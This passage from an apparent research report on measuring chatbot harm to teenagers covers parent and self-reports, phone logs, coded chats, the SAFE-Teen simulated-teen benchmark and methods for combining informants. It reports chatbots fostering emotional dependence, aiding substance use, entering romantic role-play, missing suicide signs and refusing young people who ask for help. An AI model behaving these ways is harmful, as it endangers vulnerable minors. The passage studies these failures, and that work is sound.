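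Driscoll's study has a similar limitation. The researchers showed 24 parents 12 simulated exchanges, each with one question from a child and one reply. In one exchange, a child asked whether to climb on the roof to see the stars better. In preliminary work with four parents, longer conversations took three to five times as long to review and raised largely the same concerns. That is consistent with parents judging by events, but it is very weak evidence because it comes from only four parents from the researchers' own networks.

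Asking parents for dates and counts before asking for an opinion can help an evaluator distinguish a single incident from a pattern. A father who saw one bad message in March and a father who has seen one every week since could give the same answer to "How worried are you about the chatbot?" Some single events, such as a suicide threat, deserve immediate action for the child's safety, but taking that action doesn't require the evaluator to conclude that the chatbot has been harming the child for months.

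### When the company tells the parent

Parents no longer depend entirely on what they notice themselves. According to OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, a help page for families, a parent and a teenager can link their accounts if both agree. The parent can then change certain settings and block use at set hours, but can't read the conversations. OpenAI notifies the parent when its systems and trained reviewers identify activity that may indicate a serious self-harm concern, and when it bans the teenager's account over conversations relating to violence. Each teenager can link to only one parent or guardian at a time. Either side can end the link, and OpenAI tells the parent if the teenager does.

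OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* describes how the company responds to possible self-harm. Software detects possible danger, a small team reviews the case, and the company contacts the parents if there are signs of acute distress. HLTH's *OpenAI Introduces Parental Controls With Mental Health Notifications* (2025) reports that the company would rather send parents an occasional false alarm than stay silent.

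That preference is sensible for safety, but it complicates measurement. In an invented example, 10,000 teenagers have linked accounts and 100 of them are in acute distress. The system alerts the parents of 80 of those 100, and wrongly alerts the parents of 1% of the other 9,900. Parents receive 179 alerts, 99 of them false, and the parents of 20 teenagers in distress receive none. If a researcher surveys parents a week later, the 99 who received false alerts may report more concern about their child although nothing about the child has changed.

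Alerts also make a parent's report less independent of the log. Suppose a company's software flags a conversation and notifies the father, who then tells an evaluator he fears his daughter may hurt herself. He may only be repeating the alert, in which case the evaluator has one source of evidence rather than two. If he had already noticed that she was giving away her belongings, his report would add something new. An evaluator should therefore ask whether he received an alert, when it came, and what he had noticed before then.

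A parent who has received no alert may be wrongly reassured. Nora's conversations about her friends wouldn't trigger one, nor would long hours of use or growing attachment to the AI. A teenager can also refuse to link accounts, or use a different app. Families who link accounts probably differ from those who don't, so a study that recruits only linked families would miss many of the teenagers with the most to hide.

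Many parents want more than alerts. One in Yu's study suggested weekly summaries that flag words such as "suicide" or "bullied", and others wanted an explanation of what was inappropriate and why. Such summaries could help a parent see patterns, but they would also make the parent's report depend on what the company chose to include, even when that company's product is the one being evaluated. A father who reads each week that his daughter discussed "friendships and school" may sincerely tell an evaluator that her use is harmless. A trial could check for this effect by randomly assigning some families to receive summaries and comparing those parents' ratings with the ratings of parents who don't, as long as every family still received urgent safety alerts.

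### Authority is not evidence

A guardian can usually decide whether a child joins a study, which apps the child may install, and whether to seek treatment, but this authority does not make the guardian a better witness. A grandmother who lives with a girl but has no legal authority may know much more about her sleep than a father who has full authority but sees her on alternate weekends. The FDA guidance treats observation separately from legal status. It suggests that researchers set a minimum amount of regular contact for anyone who serves as an observer, and it allows other caregivers, such as a teacher, to serve if they have enough training.

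A parent who knows nothing about chatbots, or whose distress may affect what they report, still has the right to make decisions about the child. An evaluator can give that parent's answers little weight as evidence about the child's mood but still need the parent's consent to ask the child anything.

Confusing a guardian's observations with their explanations is most dangerous when the guardian is the source of the harm. Suppose that Nora had been telling the chatbot about her father's temper. He could accurately report that she leaves the table early and spends the evening in her room, but wrongly blame the app. He would also have a reason to want the conversations stopped. An evaluator who relied on his account might record that the chatbot caused her withdrawal, when he had caused it.

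Milder conflicts raise the same difficulty. Yu and colleagues point out that a reply affirming a teenager's same-sex attraction might seem supportive to an expert and harmful to a conservative parent. If that parent rates the chatbot as damaging, the rating is good evidence of the parent's values and perhaps of conflict at home, but not of damage to the teenager. Some experts in the study expected certain parents to overreact or to lack the skills to handle sensitive disclosures. One warned that a chatbot that directly contradicts parents could put a young person at risk, and suggested that it ask "What does your family think?" That might work in many homes, but it could discourage a teenager who is afraid of their family from saying more.

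Evaluators therefore need a plan for unsafe homes before they collect any data. They shouldn't pass a child's answers to the guardian by default, and they should name someone outside the household, such as a school counsellor or child-protection worker, who can act on a disclosure about a parent. Alerts also need another possible recipient, because a system that links each teenager to one guardian could send the warning to the person the teenager fears. A guardian under suspicion can still give useful evidence about bedtimes and missed school, preferably evidence that the school or another adult can confirm.

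## What conversation logs, usage data and simulated tests can show

A phone's record of when Nora had the chatbot open is useful to an evaluator who has reason to doubt her memory or her father's motives, because it depends on neither. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a 2026 review, notes that most research on the subject consists of one-off surveys, case reports and self-reported data. It recommends adding passive sensing, in which software automatically records phone use. But automatic records have gaps too, and someone still has to turn them into a score.

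### Time and frequency of use

Zhao, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity*, compared phone logs with self-reports from 495 American adolescents, most of them about 14. For three weeks, software on each phone recorded which apps were on the screen and for how long. The researchers sorted the apps into categories and averaged the time in each over the days with data. The sorting required some judgment. For example, Google's app store lists Snapchat as a communication app, but the researchers moved it to social media.

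The teenagers also estimated their own use over the same three weeks.

| | Logged hours a day | Self-reported hours a day | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All use | 4.89 | 4.73 | .45 |
| Social media | 1.64 | 1.63 | .64 |
| Gaming | 0.52 | 2.48 | .08 |

For social media, average reported and logged times were almost identical, and the correlation between them was fairly high. But when Zhao's team compared the log with teenagers' estimates for the past year, 31% had reported at least half an hour a day less than was logged, and 22% at least half an hour more. Some of these estimates may have been right, since the log covered only three weeks, which may not have been typical of the year.

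The gap in gaming time is probably due more to the log than to errors in self-report. The software ran only on phones, and the teenagers estimated that 94% of their social media time but only a third of their gaming was on a phone. A third of the 2.48 hours of gaming they reported is about 50 minutes, much closer to the 31 minutes that the software recorded. In the log, a teenager who plays on a console for four hours a night would look like someone who hardly plays. The close match in total hours is partly luck, because the teenagers' estimates included television and consoles and the log didn't.

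Chatbot use could easily have the same problem. If Nora talks to the chatbot on a laptop until midnight and then on her phone in bed, a phone log would record only the part on her phone. Time logged in Snapchat could be spent with friends or with its built-in chatbot. An evaluator measuring chatbot use should first ask which devices and apps a teenager uses, then check how many of them the log covers.

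Whole groups of teenagers can also be missing from the data. In Zhao's study, 1,483 adolescents agreed to install the software, but Apple blocked this kind of tracking, so only the Android users produced data. They were more often boys and from lower-income families than the rest of the cohort.

Teenagers who reported more social media use had slightly more internalising problems. For each extra standard deviation of reported use, symptoms were 0.06 standard deviations higher when the report covered the three weeks and 0.05 higher when it covered the past year. Logged time had no reliable relationship with internalising problems, although both measures were related to externalising problems.

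Parents had rated the symptoms, so the link can't come from teenagers answering gloomily. Zhao and colleagues suggest that self-reports partly reflect what teenagers experienced during that time, including online bullying or unfavourable comparisons with other people, which a count of minutes can't capture. That's plausible, but there are more ordinary explanations. The self-reports also covered other devices, and the link was so weak that the log could have missed it by chance. Finding a link with one measure and not the other doesn't prove that the two measures relate differently to symptoms.

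For addiction-like use of social media, the coefficient was .15 for self-reported use over the past year and .06 for logged use. Here the teenagers answered both questionnaires, so their general outlook could have inflated the larger figure. The measure that predicts symptoms better isn't necessarily the more accurate one.

Total minutes are a crude measure. The 2026 review recommends looking separately at school hours, weekends and bedtime, which would be more informative about Nora than a daily average. In *Understanding sleep and smartphone use in diverse adolescents through passive digital monitoring*, Shahnovsky, Ekstein and colleagues (2026) tested whether monitoring phones this way is feasible among adolescents from minority groups, who often face extra stress.

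### Coded conversations

An evaluator can find out what a young person uses a chatbot for by asking them or by looking at the conversations. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did both in *The Rise of AI Companions*, a study of 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. Each participant chose one main reason for using chatbots and described, in their own words, their relationship with the chatbot they used most. Of the participants, 237 also donated chat histories.

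Only 11.8% chose companionship as their main reason, but about 51% described the relationship in terms such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner". These results are compatible because the first question allowed only one reason, while an answer to the second could count in more than one category. For example, "friend and tool" counted under both companionship and productivity. A teenager who says she uses a chatbot mainly for fun may also consider it a friend, and a survey with one multiple-choice question would miss that.

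To score the donated chats, the researchers had one language model summarise each session and another sort the summaries by purpose. Three people then checked a sample and agreed with 97% of the summaries and 93% of the classifications. Those figures may slightly overstate the models' accuracy, because the checkers were judging answers the models had already given. People who code the same conversations without seeing an answer usually disagree more.

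Percentages from chat logs are easy to misread. In Zhang's study, some are shares of donors, some are shares of sessions, and others cover only certain conversations. For example, suicidal thoughts came up in 18.0% of the conversations in which users disclosed a lot about themselves, not 18% of all conversations or of all users. None of these figures can be compared directly with the 11.8% and 51%, which are shares of everyone surveyed.

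Zhang and colleagues measured companionship use by people's main reason for use, by their descriptions, and by the share of companionship sessions in their chats. On all three measures, more companionship use went with lower self-reported wellbeing. The link was stronger among heavier users when the researchers used people's main reason, but not reliably so with the other two measures. The study can't show whether companionship chats lowered anyone's wellbeing or whether unhappy people sought them out. Everyone in it was an adult, so applying the results to 14-year-olds is an inference.

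Only 21% of participants donated chats, and they chose which conversations to share and could remove sensitive passages first. Compared with other participants, donors had used Character.AI for longer, disclosed more to chatbots and had lower wellbeing. The researchers adjusted for age, gender, relationship status and length of use, but adjustment can't recover the conversations that participants didn't share.

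Evidence from children is more recent. Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues (2026), in *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots*, analysed what 3,363 American children and teenagers typed into 88 AI apps between January and September 2025. Their parents had installed Aura, a paid monitoring service with an optional keyboard that records keystrokes. The researchers grouped everything one user typed into one app on one day, which gave 42,355 "user-app-days". A language model then labelled each one with every theme that appeared in it.

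| Theme | Share of users | Share of user-app-days |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI as a tool | 83% | 62% |
| Violence | 21% | 15% |
| Sexual role-play | 16% | 15% |
| Romantic role-play | 15% | 8% |
| Support with sadness, anxiety or loneliness | 12% | 3% |

Emotional support, in the last row, can look rare or fairly common depending on the denominator: it appears in 3% of user-app-days but among one in eight users. Sexual role-play has almost the same share in both columns, which suggests that the users who did it came back to it on many days.

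The keyboard recorded only the child's side of the conversation, so if a child typed something violent, the data can't show whether the chatbot had introduced the violence. The violence theme is also broad enough to include a punch in an invented fight. Maheux and colleagues note that when a teenager works through her loneliness by writing a story, her messages may be classified as role-play instead of emotional support.

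The data have gaps like those in phone logs. A day without text could mean that the child didn't use AI or that they used a different keyboard. The study excluded chatbots inside apps with another main purpose, such as Snapchat. Eight users were one year old according to the birth dates their parents entered, so some parents probably entered the wrong date or shared the device with their child. Maheux's team think their figures may understate risky use among children in general, because parents who pay for monitoring supervise more closely. But the figures could overstate it if parents tend to buy monitoring after something has worried them.

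A much smaller study, *Understanding Generative AI Risks for Youth* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), collected both sides of the conversation. The researchers recruited teenagers aged 13 to 17 and young adults aged 18 to 25, and 11 participants shared 344 chat logs. The researchers also read 30,305 Reddit posts and comments and 153 reports of AI incidents. One type of risk, in which a chatbot exploits a young person's developmental vulnerability, appeared only in the chat logs. This shows that public reports can miss a type of risk, but 11 people are far too few to show how common that risk is.

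Neither study of young people's chats measured whether the users were better or worse off afterwards.

### Simulated-user tests

A simulated-user test provides both sides of every conversation without involving a child. For SAFE-Teen, published in November 2026, Mock and colleagues had clinicians write 106 scenarios, each with a teenager's background, an opening message and facts to reveal later. The researchers expanded these into 983 versions. Two versions might be identical until the chatbot suggests telling a parent, which the teenager accepts in one and refuses in the other. A language model wrote the teenager's messages for up to 20 exchanges, and another scored the chatbot as pass, partial or fail on each applicable criterion from a list of 22.

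A teen-aware prompt cut the failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9% across 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots. The prompt gave the user's age range, put safety first, and told the chatbot to avoid romance and discourage emotional dependence. It reduced some types of failure much more than others.

| Failure | No added prompt | Teen-aware prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging emotional dependence, or not reducing it | 54% | 15% |
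| Helping with dangerous substance use | 56% | 22% |
| Romantic or sexual relationship with the user | 26% | 5% |
| Missing indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |
| Not checking for suicidal intent and injury after self-harm | about 75% | about 75% |

The last two hardly changed. Chatbots followed explicit instructions about what to avoid, but the prompt didn't make them better at noticing a hint or asking the right question. They also continued to offer diagnoses, failing the criterion on diagnosing mental health conditions 60% of the time even with the prompt.

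Results on emotional dependence improved, but mostly through partial passes, which rose from 42% to 67%. Full passes rose from about 4% to only 18%.

In the headline figures, a chatbot fails a criterion in a scenario if it fails in any version of that scenario, so the 43% rate is higher than the share of individual conversations that went badly. For example, a chatbot with an independent 10% chance of failing in each of five versions would fail at least once in 41% of scenarios. When Mock's team compared single versions in which the teenager accepted or declined outside help, the failure rates without the prompt were 19.9% and 23.7%. The "any version" rule is still defensible for a safety test, because real teenagers will respond in all of these ways.

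Testing with longer conversations reveals problems that a single question would miss. In one transcript, a simulated 14-year-old who has talked to the chatbot every night for months asks it to say "I love you". The chatbot explains several times that it has no feelings, but after more pleading it types the words. It would have passed a test that stopped at its first reply. Of the six other evaluations that Mock and colleagues compare with their own, only two score the full conversation. MinorBench, for example, checks single answers to 299 test items.

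The scores depend on two language models, one playing the teenager and one judging. Clinicians rated the simulated teenager as mostly or very realistic, but no adolescents checked it. To test the judge, clinicians scored 30 conversations before seeing its answers. The judge matched the majority view in 91% of cases, but most of those were decisions that a criterion didn't apply. On the 58 cases where both the judge and the clinicians had scored a reply, agreement was .66 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance. Agreement among the clinicians was only .55 across all ratings, so part of the problem is that experts disagree about what a safe reply is.

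The 18 chatbots were also general-purpose models, which the researchers accessed through programming interfaces. A companion app may add its own instructions and character, so these results can't replace a test of the app Nora uses.

### How child-safety experts judge replies

Cha and colleagues asked 19 American practitioners, including social workers, therapists and psychologists, to judge chatbots' replies to invented messages from young people in trouble. Many safety benchmarks count a refusal as a success, but the practitioners often saw it as a failure because a young person who finally asks for help and gets none may conclude that asking is pointless.

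Cha's team also found dangerous replies that contained no prohibited content. In one scenario, a 14-year-old asks for gift ideas for a 33-year-old partner, and one of the chatbots helps without mentioning the age gap. In another, a young person mentions failing a test and asks where to find high bridges. The team calls the absence of prohibited content "surface-level safety" and contrasts it with "practical safety", meaning whether a reply is likely to improve or worsen the young person's situation.

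SAFE-Teen comes closer to measuring practical safety than most benchmarks. Ten of its 22 criteria begin with "Do not", and a chatbot could satisfy nearly all of those by refusing. But most of the other 12 require it to notice a risk, ask about it or direct the teenager to help, so a chatbot that refused everything would score badly. In some scenarios, an adult turns out to be unreachable, which tests whether the chatbot can suggest someone else.

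The criteria and the practitioners agree less about how hard a chatbot should push. Mock's team examined the reasoning that some chatbots produce before they reply. In 6% of cases, the chatbot noticed a risk but decided to skip or delay a required step, almost always because the teenager had already refused help. The judge failed 68% of those replies. But some of Cha's practitioners disliked replies that pressed a list of steps on a child who might just want to be heard. Most practitioners would presumably still insist on certain steps when a child might be suicidal, but a stricter reply may not be better for a lonely teenager.

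Details that a fixed criterion would probably ignore can also matter. One practitioner thought that a child who doesn't see a relationship as abusive would never call a number labelled "national sexual assault". A reply containing that number could meet a requirement to refer the child to help and still be useless. The practitioners also disagreed when a chatbot told a child to talk to their mother. One considered the advice very dangerous and another endorsed it, and who was right would depend on the mother.

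An evaluator could use these disagreements by reporting how many experts would pass each reply, not only the majority view. A reply that every expert fails needs fixing, but when experts disagree, the chatbot may need to ask another question before giving advice, which most of the practitioners recommended anyway.

### From a bad reply to a harmed child

The practitioners were predicting how a child would react to a reply, and SAFE-Teen used simulated teenagers instead of real ones. A simulated teenager can't lose sleep or drift away from friends, so the test measures the system's conduct but can't measure its effect on anyone's wellbeing.

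Estimating a chatbot's effect on real teenagers from simulated tests would require knowing how often teenagers send such messages, whether they believe the replies and act on them, and what they would have done without the chatbot. In one SAFE-Teen conversation, a simulated 16-year-old has nightmares about an aunt who used to hit them and keeps asking whether this is post-traumatic stress disorder. The chatbot eventually says it probably is, which counts as a failure. A real teenager might take that answer to their therapist and get better treatment, or might decide they no longer need to tell the therapist, but the transcript and score would be the same in both cases.

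A chatbot could also pass every criterion and still do harm. SAFE-Teen's conversations last at most 20 exchanges, so the test can't detect a chatbot that gives only sensible replies but keeps a teenager awake until one in the morning for two months.

Simulated tests are still the best of these measures for comparing systems. Researchers can put every chatbot in the same situations, including dangerous ones that no ethics committee would allow with real children, and can repeat the tests after each update.

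### The privacy cost of reading a minor's conversations

Real conversations are better evidence of what happens to real children, but reading them is a serious intrusion. Nora's log contains things she has told nobody else, as well as private information about two friends who never agreed to take part in a study. If her parents or her school saw it, she could face consequences for something she wrote when she felt worst.

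The studies of chat data handled consent differently. Zhang's participants were adults who chose to donate their data. Yu, Liu and their colleagues got consent from the young people and, for minors, from their parents as well. Maheux's team used data from families who had already accepted Aura's terms, which allow research on de-identified, aggregated information, and an ethics board waived any further consent. The waiver avoided the bias of studying only volunteers, but it let researchers analyse children's private messages without asking the children. When an evaluation is planned in advance, there seems to be little reason not to ask teenagers for consent.

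The simplest privacy protection is to collect less data. An evaluator who only wants to know whether Nora chats after midnight needs only the message times, not the text. If the content matters, a few randomly chosen weeks of messages may be enough.

Software can also do much of the processing before any person sees the text. Zhang's team gave participants a tool to review and redact chats on their own computers before uploading them. A model on the researchers' server then summarised the chats, and the team sent only the summaries to an outside company's model, which sorted them by purpose. Maheux's team used an outside company's model to code the text children had typed, under an agreement that the company would retain none of it. Keeping the raw text in-house is safer where the evaluator has the equipment. Coding conversations on the teenager's own device and sending back only the labels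 would be safer still, though researchers would need some volunteers' full conversations to check the labels.

All of these protections lose information. Teenagers may redact the passages an evaluator most needs, so the tool should at least record how much they removed. Summaries lose the exact wording of a reply, which matters when judging whether "I will always be there for you" encourages dependence. Maheux and colleagues published invented quotations in place of real ones, which protects the children but prevents readers from judging the coding.

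But privacy can also make the data more accurate. A teenager who expects her father to read her chats may delete them or move to another app, leaving a log that looks more innocent than her actual use. An evaluator should promise that neither parents nor the chatbot company will see an individual's conversations, and design the study so that the promise is easy to keep.

That promise needs the same exception for emergencies as a confidential survey, but anonymity makes the exception hard to honour. A researcher who finds a suicide plan in a fully anonymous log can't contact the child who wrote it. A clinic or another independent body could hold the list that links records to names and use it only when a life may be at risk. The teenager should also know in advance how soon anyone will read the log, because a researcher who first opens it three months later can't help her during the emergency.

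## Ways of combining the reports

An evaluator who has Nora's answers, her father's answers and a coded version of her chat log still has to decide whether the chatbot is harming her. Every rule for combining the three depends on an assumption about why they disagree, and researchers often adopt a rule without stating its assumption. Most of the formulas below use standardised scores, written *z*, which show how many standard deviations a report is above or below the average for that kind of informant.

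### Relying on one informant

The simplest rule is to pick one person and ignore the rest:

score = *z*(child), or score = *z*(parent)

Relying on one informant assumes that the others would add nothing. This is sometimes reasonable. For example, the father's opinion isn't needed to establish whether Nora likes the chatbot. But clinicians take the same approach to much broader questions. *Systematic Integration of Multi-Informant Externalizing Ratings in Clinical Settings*, by Aitken, Plamondon and colleagues, cites research showing that clinicians judge whether a young person's treatment is working largely from what parents report.

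A single report typically fails by leaving out what only the other person knows. In *Diagnostic efficiency and validity of the DSM-oriented Child Behavior Checklist*, a study of young people at Swedish clinics, the young person's depression scale and the parent's each explained 24% of the variation in who had a depressive disorder. Together they explained 36%, so each report added useful information that the other lacked.

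*Using the 11-item Version of the RCADS to Identify Anxiety* similarly found that parents' and adolescents' answers both helped distinguish adolescents referred to a clinic for anxiety from those in the community. The parents' answers seemed to help more, but that comparison probably favours parents, because a parent who notices anxiety is more likely to take the child to a clinic.

### Either report, or both

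Two other rules treat each report as a yes or a no. The "either" rule flags a child if the child or the parent reports harm, which makes sense if informants miss harm more often than they report harm that isn't there. The "both" rule flags a child only if both do, which makes sense if a report of harm from only one of them is probably a mistake.

In an invented example, a chatbot is harming 100 of 1,000 teenagers. Self-report has a sensitivity of .6 and guardian report .4, so the teenagers report 60 of the 100 cases and the guardians report 40. Both have a specificity of .9, so each wrongly reports harm for 90 of the other 900 teenagers. Their errors are independent, so a guardian is no more likely to miss harm that the teenager doesn't report than harm that the teenager does report.

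The "either" rule misses a harmed teenager only if both informants do:

sensitivity of "either" = 1 − (1 − .6) × (1 − .4) = .76

specificity of "either" = .9 × .9 = .81

The "both" rule needs two correct reports to find a harmed teenager, and two wrong ones to raise a false alarm:

sensitivity of "both" = .6 × .4 = .24

specificity of "both" = 1 − (.1 × .1) = .99

| Rule | Harmed teenagers found | False alarms | Share of flagged teenagers who are harmed |
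|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report only | 60 | 90 | 40% |
| Guardian report only | 40 | 90 | 31% |
| Either | 76 | 171 | 31% |
| Both | 24 | 9 | 73% |

The best rule depends on how much worse it is to miss a harmed teenager than to raise a false alarm. Compared with self-report alone, "either" finds 16 more harmed teenagers but adds 81 false alarms, so it is better only if a miss is more than about five times as bad as a false alarm. "Both" avoids 81 false alarms but misses 36 more harmed teenagers, so it is better only if a miss is less than about 2.25 times as bad. Between those two ratios, self-report alone is best.

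Missing suicidal thoughts is surely more than five times as bad as an unnecessary conversation with a counsellor, but missing mild irritability may not be.

Neither rule gives a usable estimate of how common harm is. In the example, the true rate is 10%, but "either" flags 24.7% of the teenagers and "both" flags 3.3%. They also distort comparisons between chatbots. If a safer chatbot harmed 50 teenagers instead of 100, the number flagged by "either" would fall by only 12%, from 247 to about 219, because most of the flags were false alarms.

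### When the errors are correlated

Informants' errors are unlikely to be independent of each other. A teenager who hides her distress on a questionnaire has probably hidden it from her father too. Both of them could also wrongly blame a chatbot for the effects of a bad week at school.

If *a* and *b* are the chances that each informant reports harm, and *ρ* is the correlation between their answers among teenagers who are all harmed (or all unharmed), then

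chance that both report harm = *ab* + *ρ* × √(*a*(1 − *a*) × *b*(1 − *b*))

With a correlation of .3 in each group, "either" finds 69 harmed teenagers instead of 76, with 147 false alarms instead of 171. "Both" finds 31 instead of 24, but its false alarms rise from 9 to 33, so the share of flagged teenagers who are harmed falls from 73% to 48%. Correlated errors weaken the "both" rule most, because the evaluator thinks two people have confirmed the harm when they may only have made the same mistake.

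In the extreme case where the guardian reports harm only when the teenager does, the "either" rule gives the same result as self-report alone.

Teenagers and guardians can also miss different cases. Suppose 100 teenagers were harmed, 40 of them said they were fine, and guardians noticed harm only in those 40. Accepting a report of harm from either informant would identify all 100, while requiring both to report it would identify none. An evaluator should therefore prefer a second informant who notices what the first one misses, even if that informant is less accurate overall.

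### The two rules in real studies

Researchers often have to check one informant against the other because there is no gold standard for wellbeing. *Depression and suicidal behavior in adolescents* used the same diagnostic interview for major depression with adolescents and their parents. The adolescent's interview had a sensitivity of .86 and a specificity of .38 when the parent's was the standard, and the parent's had a sensitivity of .66 and a specificity of .67 when the adolescent's was the standard.

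Both pairs of figures come from the same 50 families. The published percentages imply that both informants reported depression in 25 families, only the adolescent did in 13, only the parent did in 4, and neither did in 8. The "either" rule would therefore diagnose 42 adolescents, and the "both" rule would diagnose 25. The sensitivity and specificity figures show how far the two informants agree, but not which of them is right.

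The "both" rule, which counts a case only if both informants report it, can't find more cases than the weaker informant does. *Cutting a Long Story Short?* compared brief questions to parents, nurses and young children with a diagnostic assessment. A single question to parents identified 68% of the cases the assessment found, but the children's own answers, taken together, identified only 14%. Requiring the children to confirm their parents' concerns would have missed at least 86% of the cases.

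For ADHD, *Differential utility of teacher and parent–teacher combined information* recommends "either" for finding milder cases and "both" for judging severity. It suggests "either" particularly for groups clinicians tend to overlook, such as girls and older children. But it warns that counting every symptom a parent or teacher reports can push many children towards the maximum, which makes severe cases hard to tell from moderate ones.

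Researchers can apply these rules to whole diagnoses or to single symptoms, and the results may differ. *Interparental Relationship Discord and Adolescent Psychopathology in a United States Probability Sample* counted a symptom of depression or a behaviour disorder as present if either the adolescent or the parent reported it. Suppose a diagnosis requires five symptoms, and Nora reports three while her father reports three different ones. Neither report is enough for a diagnosis, but the two combined are. The diagnosis could be correct if each of them knows about symptoms the other doesn't, or it could be the result of adding together two sets of minor complaints.

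With continuous scores, the equivalent of "either" is to take the highest rating, which inflates scores. If informants' ratings follow a normal distribution and correlate at .28, the higher of two ratings will average almost half a standard deviation above the mean, and the highest of three about 0.7 above. Children with more informants therefore look worse off just because more people answered.

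### Averaging

An average gives each informant equal weight:

score = (*z*(child) + *z*(parent)) ÷ 2

Standardising each informant's scores before averaging them prevents the informant whose scores vary more from having more influence. *Behavioral inhibition and dual mechanisms of anxiety risk* combined 15-year-olds' and parents' anxiety ratings this way. It cites earlier work in which the averaged score was related to a wider variety of anxious behaviours in everyday settings than either report alone.

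Averaging assumes that both informants are about equally good and that their disagreements are mostly error, which cancels out. If that were true, the reliability of an average of *k* reports with a correlation of *r* between them would be

reliability = *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

For a parent and child who correlate at .28, this comes to .44, and a third informant with the same correlations would raise it to .54. Both are well below the .70 that researchers usually want for comparing groups. So even if the assumption behind averaging is right, the average of two reports is a fairly poor measure of what they have in common. If the assumption is wrong, the average also discards information. A teenager who rates her distress at +2 while her father rates it at −1 would get the same score if the two ratings were reversed, although an evaluator would probably want to do quite different things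 for her in each case.

### A shared latent factor

A latent factor is something that researchers don't measure directly but infer from the correlations between the things they do measure. In the simplest version, each informant's score has two parts:

*z*(informant) = loading × shared factor + unique part

Each informant's loading shows how closely their reports follow the shared factor. Unlike an average, this method can give some informants more weight than others. It assumes that informants agree only because of the child's real condition, and it usually treats the part of each report that is unique to the informant as error. Under these assumptions, the correlation between two informants equals the product of their loadings, so researchers can calculate three informants' loadings from the three correlations between them.

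Charamut and colleagues collected ratings of 134 adolescents from the adolescents themselves, their parents, and observers who watched them on video. For anxiety in social interactions, the correlations were .39 between adolescent and parent, .32 between adolescent and observer, and .24 between parent and observer. Therefore

(adolescent's loading)² = (.39 × .32) ÷ .24 = .52

The adolescent's loading is about .72. The same method gives .54 for the parent and .44 for the observer, so about 80% of the variation in the observers' scores would be unique to them under the model.

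For depression, the three correlations were .34, .10 and .003, which would make the adolescent's squared loading about 11, an impossible value because the maximum is 1. Parents and observers hardly agreed about depression, so it makes little sense to say that one shared factor explains all three reports. Sampling error may partly explain the impossible value, since a slightly higher correlation between parents and observers would bring the loading within range.

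With only two informants, there is one correlation but two unknown loadings, so the researcher has to make an extra assumption, such as that the loadings are equal. An evaluator who has reports only from Nora and her father is usually in this position.

The shared factor is not necessarily the truth about the child either. If Nora's mother and father have talked about her and reached the same wrong conclusion, their mistake becomes part of the factor.

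### The trifactor model

The trifactor model, which Soland and Kuhfeld (2021), in *Examining the performance of the trifactor model for multiple raters*, trace to a 2013 paper, keeps the informants' separate views instead of discarding them. It works with the individual questions on a form and divides each answer into parts:

answer = baseline + *a* × consensus + *b* × informant's perspective + *c* × question + noise

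Suppose Nora and her father each answer the same five questions about her mood. The model has one consensus factor for what they agree on, two perspective factors for what is particular to each, and one question factor for each question. The question factors are needed because both may rate "worries a lot" highly for reasons specific to worrying, even if they agree about little else. Without these factors, that agreement would inflate the consensus factor.

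In its basic form, the model assumes that all these factors are unrelated. It works best when informants answer matching questions, because it can't separate a question factor from noise if only one person answered the question.

The main attraction of the trifactor model is that researchers can test what predicts each of its parts. *A Trifactor Model Approach to Understand School-Aged Children's Psychosocial Adjustment* (2025) applied it to 870 American military families with children aged 4 to 12, using scores for groups of questions from mothers, fathers and teachers. Parents with more symptoms of post-traumatic stress reported more internalizing problems in their children than the other informants did. The standardised coefficient between a parent's symptoms and that parent's own perspective factor was .33 for fathers and .20 for mothers. Neither parent's symptoms were reliably related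 to the consensus factor for these problems.

As in the earlier studies of distressed parents, this could mean that the parents exaggerate or that their children really have more problems at home. A perspective factor combines bias and private knowledge, and the model cannot separate them without an outside criterion.

The consensus factor in this study could lean towards the parents' shared view of life at home, because mothers' and fathers' ratings correlated at about .5, compared with about .3 between parents and teachers. The children gave no reports for this analysis, and a consensus among three adults could easily leave out a feeling that the child had told nobody about.

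The model is also hard to fit. The three kinds of factor left so little variation unexplained in some scores that the software could produce negative variances, which are impossible. The researchers fixed those values by hand and ran the models again. An evaluator with a few dozen families would probably have more trouble with this, and might be better off with a simpler method.

### Whether the complicated models predict better

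Aitken and colleagues compared several ways of combining reports on 2,264 young people aged 6 to 18 who had been referred to a Canadian hospital's mental health service. Parents, teachers and the young people themselves rated externalizing problems, but many families were missing at least one report. The researchers tried to predict how impaired each young person was in daily life, whether they had more than one psychiatric diagnosis, and how many times they had been seen at the hospital.

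One method took the highest rating. Another entered the three informants' ratings separately:

predicted outcome = *b*₁ × parent + *b*₂ × teacher + *b*₃ × child

Three of the methods were more elaborate and used latent factors, and two of those three also took age and sex into account. Keeping the ratings separate predicted impairment best, and taking the highest rating predicted it worst. For the other two outcomes, the methods differed little.

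The result for impairment is weaker than it looks, because parents had also rated the impairment. In the method that performed best, the parent's rating had a coefficient of .67, compared with .11 for the teacher's and .04 for the child's. A method that keeps the parent's rating separate can benefit fully from any bias that affects both of the parent's forms. The latent-factor model also fitted the data rather poorly by the usual standards, so this wasn't a strong test of such models.

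The other two outcomes came from health records. The parent's and teacher's ratings helped to predict whether a young person had more than one diagnosis, but the young person's own rating didn't. Self-report did help to predict the number of hospital visits, with a coefficient of .12, compared with .10 for the parent's rating, while the teacher's rating contributed almost nothing. Aitken's team suggest that young people's answers may reflect how much help they feel they need. These effects are small, but they are a reason not to drop self-report just because it doesn't predict what parents say.

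Keeping the reports separate avoids most of the assumptions behind the other methods, but it still needs an outcome to predict, and the weights depend on that outcome. An evaluator without an independent measure of harm can't calculate *b*₁, *b*₂ and *b*₃.

### How the Satellite Model works

Kraemer, Measelle and colleagues (2003), in *A New Approach to Integrating Data From Multiple Informants in Psychiatric Assessment*, argued that choosing the right set of informants matters more than how many there are. Their method later became known as the Satellite Model, by analogy with satellite navigation. Satellites close together in the sky can't fix a position accurately, and informants who all see the child in the same way have the same limitation.

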